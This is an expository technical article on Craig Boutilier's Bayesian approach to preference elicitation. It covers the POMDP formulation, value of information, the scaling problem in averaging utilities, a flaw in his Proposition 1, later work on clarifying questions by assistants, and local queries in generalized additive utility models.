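# Craig Boutilier's Bayesian approach to preference elicitation: POMDPs and generalized additive utilities

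## Choosing for someone whose preferences are uncertain

Preference elicitation is the process of asking a person questions to learn enough about their preferences to make or recommend a good decision for them. It is part of both decision analysis and artificial intelligence, and its uses range from product websites to medical advice. Software that advises a patient may have good data on how likely each treatment is to cause each result, but it usually has to ask how much the patient would mind each result, because people differ. Answering questions takes time and effort, so the software also has to decide which ones to ask and when to stop.

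The computer scientist Craig Boutilier, then at the University of Toronto, treated choosing for someone with uncertain preferences as a planning problem in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002). A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of acting over time when the true state is hidden and can only be inferred from noisy signals. Here the hidden state is what the person wants. Boutilier and Darius Braziunas later showed how to ask about a few attributes of an outcome at a time when the person's preferences can be written as a sum of small, possibly overlapping terms, known as a generalized additive independence (GAI) model. Both methods are Bayesian. The system keeps a probability distribution over the person's possible preferences, revises it after each answer, and uses it to judge whether another question is worth asking.

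### Utilities and standard gambles

Boutilier assumes a finite set of decisions and a finite set of outcomes. Each decision d leads to each outcome s with a known probability, Pr(s | d). A utility function u gives every outcome a number between 0 and 1, such that the person prefers the decision with the higher expected utility:

EU(d, u) = Σ Pr(s | d) · u(s), summed over all outcomes s.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used a model of prenatal testing for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests or neither. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling raises it more than amniocentesis does, but it is more accurate and can be done earlier in the pregnancy. Medical statistics give the probabilities, but how bad a miscarriage would be compared with,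 say, not knowing the condition of the fetus depends on the woman. Clinicians had often used one utility function for everybody, which led them to advise all women over 35 to have a test. In the model, the best choice depended heavily on the woman's own utilities, and a universal rule would rarely suit everyone.

The usual way to measure a utility is the standard gamble query. The system asks whether the person prefers outcome s for certain to a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst outcome otherwise. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, so the lottery's expected utility is l · 1 + (1 − l) · 0 = l. If the person prefers s, u(s) is at least l. At the value of l where the person is indifferent, u(s) equals l. In medicine, as Chajewska and colleagues describe it, the interviewer might ask whether a patient would take a pill that cures a given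 condition with probability l and otherwise causes a painless death.

This inference depends on the person choosing by expected utility, and there is good evidence that people often do not. Hines (2011), in *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, recounts a well-known experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In it, 80% of participants preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet 65% preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice differs from the first only in that both chances of winning are divided by four, so no assignment of utilities to the sums of money can produce both majorities' choices. In cumulative prospect theory, a rival theory that fits such data better, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. With Hines's figures, a two-thirds chance of the best outcome has a weight of about 0.56. Someone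 whose utility for s is 0.6 would then prefer s to that lottery, and the system would wrongly conclude that u(s) is above 0.66. Boutilier's model allows for mistaken answers but treats them as random noise, whereas this error would recur in the same direction every time.

### Why the system should not ask about everything

One yes-or-no answer puts a bound on one utility. To narrow the range for u(s), an interviewer repeats the question with different values of l until the answer changes, then starts again with another outcome. The prenatal model has more than 70 outcomes, even after removing impossible and very unlikely ones. Halving each utility's interval four times, to a width of about 0.06, would take about 280 questions, all about unpleasant hypothetical choices.

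The answers are also not very reliable. Chajewska and colleagues cite evidence that different elicitation techniques give very different results for the same person, that many people remain inconsistent even after training, and that the final number depends on the order in which the interviewer tries the values of l. Errors are most common near the point of indifference, where most of the questions in a search for the exact utility fall.

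A good decision seldom requires knowing the exact utility function. An outcome's utility is irrelevant if no available decision can lead to that outcome. Knowing some other utilities would barely improve the choice, and Boutilier argues that a system can ignore these too when the effort of learning them outweighs the improvement. Sometimes a comparison is enough, as in Hines's example of a decision that depends only on whether one outcome has more than twice the utility of another.

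### Acting on a belief state

The system therefore needs a way to act on partial knowledge. Chajewska and colleagues treated a new patient's utility function as a random draw from a known distribution. They thought this reasonable in medicine because research centres already held large databases of patients' utilities, gathered for cost-benefit studies of treatments. The population's distribution is the starting point for each new patient, and the system updates it using her answers.

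Boutilier adopts the same idea. The belief state is a probability density P over all possible utility functions, that is, over all ways of giving each outcome a number from 0 to 1. Under P, the expected utility of a decision is its average over the possible functions:

EU(d, P) = ∫ EU(d, u) P(u) du.

Because EU(d, u) is linear in the utilities, the system needs only the mean utility of each outcome to find the best decision. The expected utility of that decision, MEU(P), measures how well the system can do if it stops asking questions now.

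When the person gives response r to question q, Bayes' rule turns P into a new belief state:

P(u | r) = Pr(r | q, u) P(u) / ∫ Pr(r | q, u′) P(u′) du′.

Functions that made the response likely gain weight and the others lose it. The term Pr(r | q, u) is the response model, which the two papers define differently. Chajewska and colleagues assume that answers are correct, so if the patient says that u(s) is above l, they eliminate every function that gives s a lower value. Boutilier gives each type of question fixed rates of false yeses and false noes, so an answer shifts the weights without ruling out any function. That is safer, but fixed rates don't reflect the finding that people err mostly near indifference. The general formula allows an error rate that rises there.

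### What a question is worth

Suppose a system must choose between two options. The safe one has a utility of 0.5, perhaps because it is an even lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The other leads for certain to an outcome s. The system has no information about u(s), the utility of s, so its belief is uniform between 0 and 1. The mean of u(s) is 0.5, so a system that decides now gets an expected utility of 0.5 from either option.

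Now suppose the system first asks whether u(s) exceeds 0.5, and the user answers truthfully. Half the time the answer is yes. The belief is then uniform between 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.75, and the system chooses s. Otherwise it takes the safe option and gets 0.5. Its expected utility before asking is therefore 0.5 · 0.75 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.625, so the question raises expected utility by 0.125.

That gain is the question's expected value of information, or EVOI. In general,

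EVOI(q) = Σ Pr(r | q) · MEU(P given r) − MEU(P), summed over the possible responses r.

EVOI is never negative, since the system can always ignore the answer. It is zero when no answer would change the decision. Boutilier gives each question a cost c(q), which covers the time, mental effort and anything else needed to answer it. A question is worth asking if its EVOI exceeds that cost. In the example, the question is worth asking at a cost of 0.08, for a net gain of 0.045, but not at a cost of 0.2. Cost and utility have to be in the same unit for this comparison. A cost of 0.08 means that answering is as bad for the person as losing eight percentage points of the chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst.

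Noise in the answers quickly reduces the gain. If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the mean of u(s) after a yes is 0.9 · 0.75 + 0.1 · 0.25 = 0.7, and the EVOI falls from 0.125 to 0.1. At an error rate of 20%, the EVOI is 0.075, so the question is no longer worth 0.08.

The concept of value of information dates from the 1960s. Chajewska and colleagues applied it to choosing elicitation questions, and Boutilier describes their work as the main exception to a general neglect of the trade-off between elicitation effort and decision quality. Their system computes the best strategy under its current belief and stops if that strategy is good enough. Otherwise, it asks the question with the highest EVOI, updates its belief based on the answer, and repeats the process. Successive questions often concern different outcomes because the system is no longer trying to find the point of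 indifference for any one of them.

A standard gamble can use any l between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many questions to compare. Chajewska and colleagues proved that only finitely many matter when the utilities of different outcomes are probabilistically independent, because the best l for an outcome always lies at a value where two strategies tie. In the small example, with truthful answers, the value of asking whether u(s) exceeds l is l(1 − l)/2. This peaks at 0.125 when l = 0.5, where s and the safe option are equally good, and is 0.045 when l = 0.9.

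Their stopping rule uses a different quantity, the expected loss from acting now instead of knowing the person's true utility function. The system estimates this loss by sampling utility functions from the belief state and computing how far the current recommendation falls short of the best one under each. It stops once the average shortfall is below a preset threshold. In the example, the expected loss is 0.125 before the question and zero after it, because the same recommendation is then best whether u(s) is 0.6 or 0.9.

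This approach is myopic because it judges each question as if it were the last one before the decision. Chajewska and colleagues considered the full calculation, over every possible sequence of later questions and answers, intractable. Boutilier's POMDP goes further than their method by planning several questions ahead. Minimax regret instead uses no probability distribution and guards against the worst case. Avoiding the distribution is appealing because averaging over utility functions raises a difficulty that more computing power would not remove.

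### The problem of scale

A person's choices do not completely determine their utility function. Multiplying every utility by a positive number a and adding a constant b changes the expected utility of each decision from EU to a · EU + b. The ranking of decisions stays the same, so both functions describe the same preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that the representation theorems of decision theory establish a utility function only up to such a change. This is harmless when one person's function is known, but not when averaging over several functions.

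In this example, there are two options, A and B, and two equally likely hypotheses about what the person wants. Under H1, A has utility 1 and B has utility 0. Under H2, A has utility 0 and B has utility 0.8. The table shows how each option's average utility changes when different numbers represent the same preferences.

| Utilities of (A, B) under H1 | Utilities of (A, B) under H2 | Average for A | Average for B | Choice |
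|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1.6) | 0.5 | 0.8 | B |
| (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.8) | 0.25 | 0.4 | B |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |

Doubling the numbers under H2 makes B win. Requiring all utilities to lie between 0 and 1 does not prevent this, because halving the numbers under H1 also makes B win. Rescaling each function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1 produces a tie, which is no better supported than the other two answers.

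Rescaling also changes the value of a question. With the numbers in the table's top row, a question that revealed for certain which hypothesis is true would raise expected utility from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4. Halving the numbers for H1 reduces the gain to 0.25. If asking the question lowers utility by 0.3, it is worth asking only with the top-row numbers.

Boutilier addressed the problem in a 2002 footnote. He wrote that taking the expectation requires certain "calibration assumptions" about the utility functions, and that a reader uneasy about this could treat utility as expected monetary value or some other surrogate. Money does provide a common unit, which may be enough for a shopping website, but it is a less suitable surrogate for the utilities of a woman deciding about a prenatal test.

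A better repair uses the standard gamble. Suppose the same outcome is best under every hypothesis and the same outcome is worst, with utilities of 1 and 0. A utility of 0.7 then means, under any hypothesis, that the person is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. If we replace an outcome with its equivalent gamble under each hypothesis, its average utility is the overall probability of getting the best outcome rather than the worst, which is sensible to maximize. H1 and H2 fail this condition if A and B are the only outcomes, since A is the best under H1 and the worst under H2. Even when the condition holds, the method assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally under every hypothesis. No standard gamble can test this assumption, because every standard gamble uses that gap as its unit of measurement.

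In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (2003), Boutilier accepts that decisions made in this way depend on how one represents the utility function, and returns to the axioms of decision theory to find the conditions under which they are sensible. The double "expected" in the title refers to two averages, one over outcomes and one over utility functions. The issue also affects the theory of games with incomplete information, which relies on distributions over the players' utilities.

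Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) met the same problem in *Loudness*, a short note from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, when they asked how a powerful AI should act if it was uncertain what humanity would want on reflection. They showed that the probability of a hypothesis and the scale of its utility function affect decisions only through their product. They called this product the hypothesis's loudness, after rescaling so that all the products sum to one. In the top row of the table, H1 has a loudness of 5/9 and H2 of 4/9. After the doubling in the next row, these become 5/13 and 8/13, although both probabilities are still one half. Fallenstein and Stiennon saw "no canonical grounds" for comparing the strength of preferences across hypotheses when the task is to learn another agent's utility function, as it is in elicitation.

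Asking questions reduces the effect of the arbitrary choice of scale. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the answer, so the ratio between two hypotheses' weights in the decision changes by the same factor as the ratio between their probabilities. If H2 starts out with twice the weight it should have, a single answer that is ten times likelier under H1 more than makes up for it. The choice of scale matters most at the beginning, when the system knows least about the person and has to decide whether to ask anything at all.

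## Elicitation as a POMDP

Myopic EVOI can get that first decision wrong. If no single answer would change the system's choice, every question has an EVOI of zero and the system asks nothing, even when two answers together would lead to a much better choice. Boutilier turned to POMDPs mainly to avoid this. He acknowledged that Chajewska, Koller and Parr's method could also look several questions ahead, but it would have to do so while the person waited. Solving a POMDP gives a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every belief state. A computer can do most of the solving in advance, and the same policy works from any starting belief.

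### The model

The hidden state is the person's utility function u, which does not change. At each step the system either asks a question q, which has cost c(q) and gets an answer that may be wrong, or makes a decision d, which ends the process and gives a reward of EU(d, u).

The value of a belief state, V(P), is the expected total reward if the system acts optimally from P onwards. Two equations define it, where Q(q, P) is the value of asking question q first:

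V(P) = the larger of MEU(P) and the highest Q(q, P) over all questions q

Q(q, P) = −c(q) + γ Σ Pr(r | q, P) · V(P given r), summed over the responses r.

Boutilier writes the cost of a question as an added term, so it must be negative. The discount factor γ is at most 1. When it is below 1, each question also reduces the final reward by delaying it, so discounting acts as a second cost.

These are Bellman equations, the standard equations of sequential decision-making. V appears on both sides because the value of an answer depends on what the system does next, which may be to ask another question. Myopic EVOI replaces V(P given r) in the second equation with MEU(P given r). Under these equations, the system stops asking and makes a decision as soon as no question is worth more than MEU(P), so it does not need a separate stopping threshold like the one Chajewska and colleagues used.

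### When no single question is worth asking

Boutilier illustrates the problem with seven outcomes and seven decisions. Decision d7 always leads to s7, whose utility lies between 0.7 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.75. The other six decisions are even gambles between neighbouring outcomes: d1 leads to s1 or s2, d2 to s2 or s3, and so on round to d6, which leads to s6 or s1. The person likes exactly one of these pairs, whose two outcomes have utilities between 0.9 and 1. The rest of s1 to s6 have utilities between 0 and 0.1. There are six equally likely hypotheses about which pair it is, b1 to b6, where d1 is best under b1, d2 under b2, and so on.

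A gamble is worth 0.95 if it is on the right pair, 0.5 if it shares one outcome with the right pair, and 0.05 otherwise. If the system asks whether u(s2) is above 0.5 and the person answers truthfully, a yes leaves b1 and b2, and a no leaves the other four.

| Hypotheses left | Expected utility of the best gamble | Expected utility of d7 |
|---|---|---|
| all six | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| b3, b4, b5 and b6 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
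| b1 and b2 | 0.725 | 0.75 |
| b1 only | 0.95 | 0.75 |

d7 is still the best decision after either answer, so the question's EVOI is zero. The other questions also have zero EVOI. Raising the threshold above 0.9 brings the best gamble closer to 0.75 after a yes, but never past it. A myopic system therefore picks d7 without asking anything.

A second question changes this. If the answer about s2 is yes, asking about s1 separates b1 from b2, and the system can take a gamble worth 0.95. If it is no, the system can ask about s4 to narrow four hypotheses to two, and then needs one more question. Two of the six hypotheses take two questions to identify and four take three, an average of 2.67. Boutilier subtracts 0.02 for each question, which reduces the plan's value by about 0.053 on average. The plan raises the value of the decision by 0.2, so the net gain is about 0.147.

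These figures assume truthful answers and no discounting. With Boutilier's error rate of 3%, yes answers about s2 and s1 suggest b1, and d1 is then worth about 0.92. No answers about s2, s4 and s1 suggest b5, and d5 is then worth about 0.875. Both values are still well above that of the safe option. Discounting matters more, since a discount factor of 0.95, which Boutilier used in another experiment, would reduce the plan's net gain from 0.147 to about 0.028 if answers were truthful.

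### Approximating the value of a question

Standard methods for solving POMDPs assume a finite number of states and actions. Here a state is a point in an n-dimensional cube, with one dimension for each outcome's utility, and there is a different question for every gamble probability l. Boutilier therefore approximates the solution.

In his experiments, the belief state is a mixture of uniform distributions. Each component spreads its probability evenly over a box, which has a lower and an upper bound for each outcome's utility. The hypotheses b1 to b6 are such boxes. Asking whether u(s) exceeds l cuts a box in two at l, and the answer reweights the pieces. With a 3% error rate, a yes multiplies the weight of the upper piece by 0.97 and that of the lower piece by 0.03, before rescaling. This update is exact, but each question can double the number of boxes, so a single box can become 1,024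 after ten questions. The program therefore drops boxes with little weight. Boutilier suggests fitting a smaller mixture to the belief state as a more accurate but slower alternative.

For each outcome, the program learns one function that estimates the value of a standard gamble query about that outcome. Its 2n + 1 inputs are the bounds of a single box and the gamble probability l. The function is quadratic because the value of a final question about a uniformly distributed utility is quadratic in l. In the earlier example with a safe option worth 0.5, that value was l(1 − l)/2. Plans with more questions require polynomials of higher degree, so the quadratic is only a rough fit.

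Training happens offline. In each step, called a backup, the program picks a box and a question, computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation using its current estimates, and adjusts the function towards the result. The first backups treat the question as the last one, so the program can compute their targets exactly. Later backups allow further questions, and for each answer the program must search for the best next value of l for every outcome. This search takes most of the training time.

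The optimal value of a question is not concave in l in general, although Boutilier states in a footnote that it is. Concavity would ensure that hill climbing finds the best l. Suppose that the safe option is worth 0.6, that u(s) is uniform between 0 and 1, and that the system can ask only one question. Any l up to 0.2 is useless, because the system would take the safe option after either answer. Above 0.2, the question's value rises to a peak at l = 0.6. Hill climbing that starts at l = 0.1 has no slope to follow.

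### The problem with Proposition 1

The program learns values for single boxes, but in use the belief state is nearly always a mixture. Boutilier's Proposition 1 is meant to bridge this gap. According to the proposition, the value of a question for a mixture is the weighted average of its values for the components:

Q(q, αP₁ + (1 − α)P₂) = α Q(q, P₁) + (1 − α) Q(q, P₂).

This would hold for a decision, whose expected utility is linear in the belief state. For a question, the proof wrongly replaces the value of the updated mixture with the average of the values of its updated components. V is a maximum over actions, and a maximum of linear functions is convex rather than linear. Averaging the components' values lets the system choose a different action for each component, as if it learned the true component right after the answer, but it has to choose one action for the whole mixture. The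 average is therefore an upper bound on the value of the question and can exceed it.

In the seven-outcome example, suppose that only b1 and b6 are left, equally likely, with truthful answers, no discounting, and a deduction of 0.02 for each question. The person likes s1 and s2 under b1, and s6 and s1 under b6. Asking about s2 reveals which hypothesis is true, so its value is 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. Asking about s4 reveals nothing because its utility is low under both hypotheses. The system would still have to ask about s2 afterwards, so the true value of asking about s4 is 0.95 − 0.04 = 0.91. Under Proposition 1, both questions are worth 0.93, because within b1 alone the system already knows that d1 is best and gets 0.95 − 0.02 whichever question it asks. The same is true of b6 and d6.

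A system that relied on these averages could not tell the useful question from the useless one. If it asked about s4, it would learn nothing useful and face the same tie again. At the start of the example, with all six hypotheses open, every question has a value of 0.93. Computing one step ahead exactly before averaging would separate the questions about s2 and s4 in the two-hypothesis case, but would still leave a tie at the start.

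The convexity of V is also why questions have any value. The current belief state is a weighted average of the belief states that could follow an answer. If V were linear, its expected value after the answer would equal its value before, and no question would be worth asking. Boutilier notes elsewhere in the paper that the value functions of finite POMDPs are piecewise linear and convex, but he does not take this into account in the proof.

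### The experiments

Boutilier checked how well the learned functions satisfied the Bellman equation by measuring the Bellman error, which is the gap between the estimated value of a question and the value that one more backup would give it.

In the smallest problem, with four outcomes and six decisions, each question carried a penalty of 0.08 and the error rate was 3%. On a 933 MHz Pentium III, the first 64,000 backups took 83 seconds and the next 160,000 took an average of 3.3 hours. Bellman error averaged about 2.5% over ten runs. Choosing an action online then took a few hundredths of a second. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, the time per full backup rose from 0.074 to 0.57 seconds, so the 240,000 full backups would have taken about 38 hours.

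In the last experiment, an agent bids on a person's behalf for four goods in four simultaneous auctions. It makes a low, medium or high bid for each good, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible decisions. Low, medium and high bids win with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.85, and a winning bid costs 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1 respectively on the utility scale. The person may want two goods together but neither one alone, so each of the 16 possible sets of goods has its own utility.

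The bidding problem also shows that a system may not need to know exact utilities. If the utilities of the goods add up, a low bid is best for a good worth less than 0.08, a medium bid for one worth between 0.08 and about 0.144, and a high bid for one worth more, so an agent can bid optimally if it knows which range each good falls in. Boutilier subtracted 0.01 from the agent's reward for each question. He reported the Bellman error of a single run, but not how well the agent bid.

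A low Bellman error shows that the estimates agree with one another, but they can agree and still be wrong, so it does not guarantee good decisions. The backups apply Proposition 1 to the mixtures that noisy answers produce, so the Bellman error cannot reveal the resulting mistake. In the seven-outcome problem, the average error of about 0.025 is also larger than the 0.02 that separates a useful question from a useless one.

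Boutilier printed two sample runs of the seven-outcome problem, in which the program reached the right decision after two or three sensible questions. He reported that the program generally asked few questions but frequently got stuck in loops or asked "nonsensical queries". In the seven-outcome problem, it sometimes kept asking about an outcome when it already had enough information to decide. He blamed the crude approximation of the value functions. The averaging rule probably contributed, since it produces this kind of tie. To keep the program from getting stuck, he allowed a question only if at least a minimum share of the probability lay on each side of the threshold l. When only b1 and b6 remain, that rule excludes the question whether u(s4) exceeds 0.5 but allows the equally useless question whether it exceeds 0.05.

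Boutilier left a systematic count of questions, including the comparison with the myopic strategy, to a longer version of the paper. The 2002 results therefore show that the computation was feasible on small problems. The case for planning ahead depends on the seven-outcome example, which he built to make the myopic method fail.

Boutilier also pointed out that a system could use the same model for its own benefit. Knowing a person's utility function helps predict what they will buy, so a seller's system could ask questions to maximize profit. Only the reward for the final decision would have to change. People might then want to conceal their preferences, and Boutilier suggested studying the resulting interaction with game theory.

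### What became of lookahead

Planning several questions ahead became practical in a simpler kind of problem, where the person has one of a finite number of goals. In *The Permutable POMDP*, Doshi and Roy (2008) considered systems such as a media player that must find out what the user wants to play. They assumed that the goals are interchangeable, meaning that all wrong guesses are equally bad and all goals are equally easy to recognize. The best type of action then depends only on how the probability is spread, not on which goals have it. A system that is 90% sure of "play CD" should take the same type of action as one that is 90% sure of "play TV", so a solver can sort the probabilities in descending order and treat the two cases as one.

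In simulations with 5 to 50 goals, this made the solver orders of magnitude faster with similar reward. When Doshi and Roy limited the solvers to 100 belief states, the standard method got worse as the number of goals grew, but theirs did not. But utility functions rarely have this symmetry. Even in the seven-outcome example, mistaking b1 for b2 leaves the person with a utility of 0.5, while mistaking it for b4 leaves 0.05.

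Boutilier later worked on recommender systems, where the number of items was the more pressing difficulty. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, including Boutilier, 2019) mentions the POMDP formulation but adopts myopic EVOI as the simpler approach. The system shows a user a few items and asks which one they like best. With a million items, there are about 500 billion possible pairs, too many to evaluate one by one. The method therefore represents each item as a list of numbers, lets those numbers vary freely, and improves a question step by step by following the gradient of its EVOI. The resulting items usually don't exist, so for each possible answer the system finds the real item it would recommend, and it uses those items as the question. Choosing a question about five items out of a million took 1 to 3 seconds, compared with almost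 18 for a greedy search.

In one experiment, Vendrov and colleagues recommended films from the MovieLens dataset to simulated users. Asking about the pair of films with the highest EVOI, found by exhaustive search, improved the recommendations fastest over the first two questions but then lost its lead. This method took six questions to cut the average loss to about a tenth of its initial level, while a crude rule that picked two possible users at random and asked about their favourite films took five. Vendrov and colleagues attributed the exhaustive method's decline to its myopic objective.

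In recent work on language-model assistants, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise describe elicitation as a POMDP, citing Boutilier's paper, but their system chooses one question at a time without planning ahead. The system, presented in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, always asks about five of 15 criteria, such as how formal or detailed an explanation should be, and predicts the rest from correlations found in other users' preferences. In tests with simulated users, picking criteria at random scored only 0.01 below the best adaptive rule on a five-point scale. They argue that the correlations make almost any answer informative about the whole profile, which leaves little for planning to add. They expect lookahead to matter more with fewer questions or a weaker model of the user, but did not test it. Because the number of questions is fixed, the system does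 not weigh the burden of asking against the benefit.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) derive a POMDP similar to Boutilier's from the theory of assistance games, in which an assistant shares the user's goal without knowing exactly what it is. Because exact planning is intractable, their assistant compares acting now with asking one question and then acting. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. They list the one-step horizon as a limitation.

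A few systems look further ahead. *Preference Construction* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates sequences of questions and answers before choosing the next question. Its reward is the reduction in uncertainty about the person's preferences, so unlike Boutilier's model, it can favor questions whose answers would not affect any decision. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a small diagnosis experiment with the same structure as the seven-outcome example, in which the best first step reveals nothing about the disease but makes later tests informative. A language model chose the tests, and a separate Bayesian calculation inferred the disease from the results. When the model was trained with a reward that looked two steps ahead, it learned to take that first step, and the inferred disease was correct 75.0% of the time after five tests,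 compared with 30.2% under a one-step reward.

An assistant that serves the same person for months can also be myopic about future tasks. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, give an example in which asking about a seat preference carries a penalty of 0.15 and knowing it improves each flight booking by 0.05. A system that considers only the current booking will never ask, although the total gain over four bookings would exceed the penalty. In their simulated benchmark, such a system learned 5.1% of the preferences that are worth asking about only if they are reused. Their method, which adds up the expected gains over future tasks, learned 80.3%.

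## Local questions in GAI utility models

Boutilier's POMDP gives every outcome its own utility. That was feasible for the 16 sets of goods in his bidding problem, but each new attribute multiplies the number of outcomes. The car-rental problem in Braziunas and Boutilier's *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2005) has 26 attributes, each with two to nine possible values, which give about 62 billion possible cars. Their model needs 378 numbers instead of a utility for each car, because it assumes that attributes interact only within small groups.

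### Additive and generalized additive utilities

The simplest GAI model is additive, meaning that utility is a sum of terms, one for each attribute. This works only if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same marginals, that is, lotteries in which each value of each attribute has the same probability.

Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024), in *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making*, give the example of a buyer who wants a Ferrari to be red but a Porsche to be blue. Suppose one lottery gives a red Ferrari or a blue Porsche, and another gives a blue Ferrari or a red Porsche, with equal probability in each case. Each make and each color has a probability of one half in both lotteries, so an additive model rates the two lotteries equally, but the buyer prefers the first.

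The same buyer wants black seats in a red car and white seats in a blue one. If x1 is the make, x2 the body color and x3 the seat color, the utility function can take the form

u(x1, x2, x3) = u1(x1, x2) + u2(x2, x3).

This is a GAI model with two factors, {make, body} and {body, seats}, which share the body color attribute. An additive model is the special case in which every factor has one attribute. At the other extreme, a single factor with all the attributes can represent any utility function.

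Peter Fishburn, who introduced the model in 1967, proved that such a sum exists exactly when the person is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same marginals on every factor. For {make, body}, the marginals are the probabilities of each combination of make and body color, regardless of the seats. The condition allows interactions between make and body color and between body color and seats, but rules out a separate interaction between make and seats.

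A second theorem of Fishburn's expresses the utility of any outcome through the utilities of a few others. It needs a default outcome, (x1⁰, x2⁰, x3⁰), which can be any outcome at all. Take an even lottery between (x1, x2, x3) and (x1⁰, x2, x3⁰), and another between (x1, x2, x3⁰) and (x1⁰, x2, x3). They have the same marginals on both factors, so their expected utilities are equal, and rearranging gives

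u(x1, x2, x3) = u(x1, x2, x3⁰) + u(x1⁰, x2, x3) − u(x1⁰, x2, x3⁰).

In the course slides *2534 Lecture 3*, Boutilier (2014) uses the same argument for additive models. With more factors, the formula adds one utility for each factor, subtracts one for the overlap of each pair, adds one for the overlap of each triple, and so on.

These made-up utilities fit the buyer's tastes:

| | Black seats | White seats |
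|---|---|---|
| Red Ferrari | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Blue Ferrari | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Red Porsche | 0.2 | 0 |
| Blue Porsche | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If the default is the red Porsche with white seats, the formula gives a blue Ferrari with black seats a utility of 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, as in the table.

### Why a term has no meaning by itself

In an additive model, a system can ask about one attribute and ignore the rest, because someone who prefers red to blue in one car prefers it in every car, by the same amount. The terms of a GAI model can't always be treated this way, because they can share attributes. If u1 is 10 for a red Ferrari and 5 for a blue one, the buyer may still prefer the blue one, other things being equal, because another term may also depend on color.

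That does not follow. For any function f of body color,

u(x1, x2, x3) = [u1(x1, x2) + f(x2)] + [u2(x2, x3) − f(x2)].

If f is −5 for red and 5 for blue, the new first term is 5 for the red Ferrari and 10 for the blue one. The total for every car is unchanged, so both versions describe the same preferences. Braziunas and Boutilier say that utility can "flow" from one factor to another through the attributes they share. u1(Ferrari, red) therefore has no true value that a question could reveal.

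Gonzales and Perny (2004), in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, dealt with this by asking only about complete outcomes. Their procedure arranges the factors in a tree, works out the whole term for a factor at the edge, removes that factor and moves inwards. If the factors form a loop, it first merges some of them into larger ones. Gonzales and Perny argued that the questions stay manageable because each compares outcomes that differ in only a few attributes. Braziunas and Boutilier doubted that people could compare complete outcomes with more than a handful of attributes.

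Gonzales and Perny defended asking about full outcomes with a four-attribute example. The first attribute has three values, and the person always prefers b1 to c1 and c1 to a1. The probability at which c1 is as good as a gamble between b1 and a1 is 0.519, 0.467 or 0.505, depending on the second attribute. A question that mentions only the first attribute therefore has no single right answer. But Gonzales and Perny also note that the third and fourth attributes do not affect these probabilities, so specifying the first two would be enough.

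### Making the questions local

Braziunas and Boutilier turned this into a general method. They start from Fishburn's canonical decomposition, which fixes each term by tying it to the utilities of complete outcomes:

u1(x1, x2) = u(x1, x2, x3⁰)

u2(x2, x3) = u(x1⁰, x2, x3) − u(x1⁰, x2, x3⁰).

In the example, u1 is the utility of the car with white seats, and u2 is the change in utility when the seats are another color. Black seats raise the utility of a red car by 0.2 and lower that of a blue car by 0.2.

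A question about a factor also has to mention the attributes in its conditioning set, which contains every attribute outside the factor that appears with one of its attributes in another factor. The conditioning set is seat color for {make, body} and make for {body, seats}.

Suppose the system asks the buyer to compare a blue Ferrari with a gamble between a red Ferrari and a red Porsche, all with white seats. Their utilities are 0.4, 0.8 and 0 respectively, so the buyer is indifferent when the gamble gives the red Ferrari with probability 0.5. With black seats, the blue Ferrari is no better than the red Porsche, and the indifference probability falls to 0. The question therefore has to specify the seat color, and the method always sets it to the default.

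With only three attributes, this saves nothing, because each factor and its conditioning set together include every attribute. The saving appears with a fourth attribute, carpet color (x4), which interacts only with seat color, through a term u3(x3, x4). A question about make and body color with white seats can leave out the carpet, because u3(white, x4) is the same for the certain outcome and both results of the gamble, so it cancels. By Braziunas and Boutilier's Theorem 3, if the conditioning set is at its default values, the values at which the remaining attributes are fixed do not affect the indifference probability.

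How much this shortens the questions depends on how the factors overlap. Braziunas and Boutilier illustrate the method with a model of seven attributes and five factors. A question about the factor {4, 5} has to mention four attributes. But the conditioning set of the factor {1, 2, 3, 6} contains the other three attributes, so a "local" question about that factor has to mention all seven, as a global question does.

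For each factor, the system picks two anchors, normally the best and worst combinations when everything else is at its default, and gives them local values of 1 and 0. The local value of any other combination is the probability of getting the first anchor at which the person is indifferent between that combination and a gamble on the two anchors. With white seats, the anchors for {make, body} are the red Ferrari and the red Porsche, and v1 is 0.5 for the blue Ferrari and 0.75 for the blue Porsche. In a Porsche, the anchors for {body, seats} are blue with white seats and red with white seats, and v2 is 1/3 for red with black seats and 2/3 for blue with black seats.

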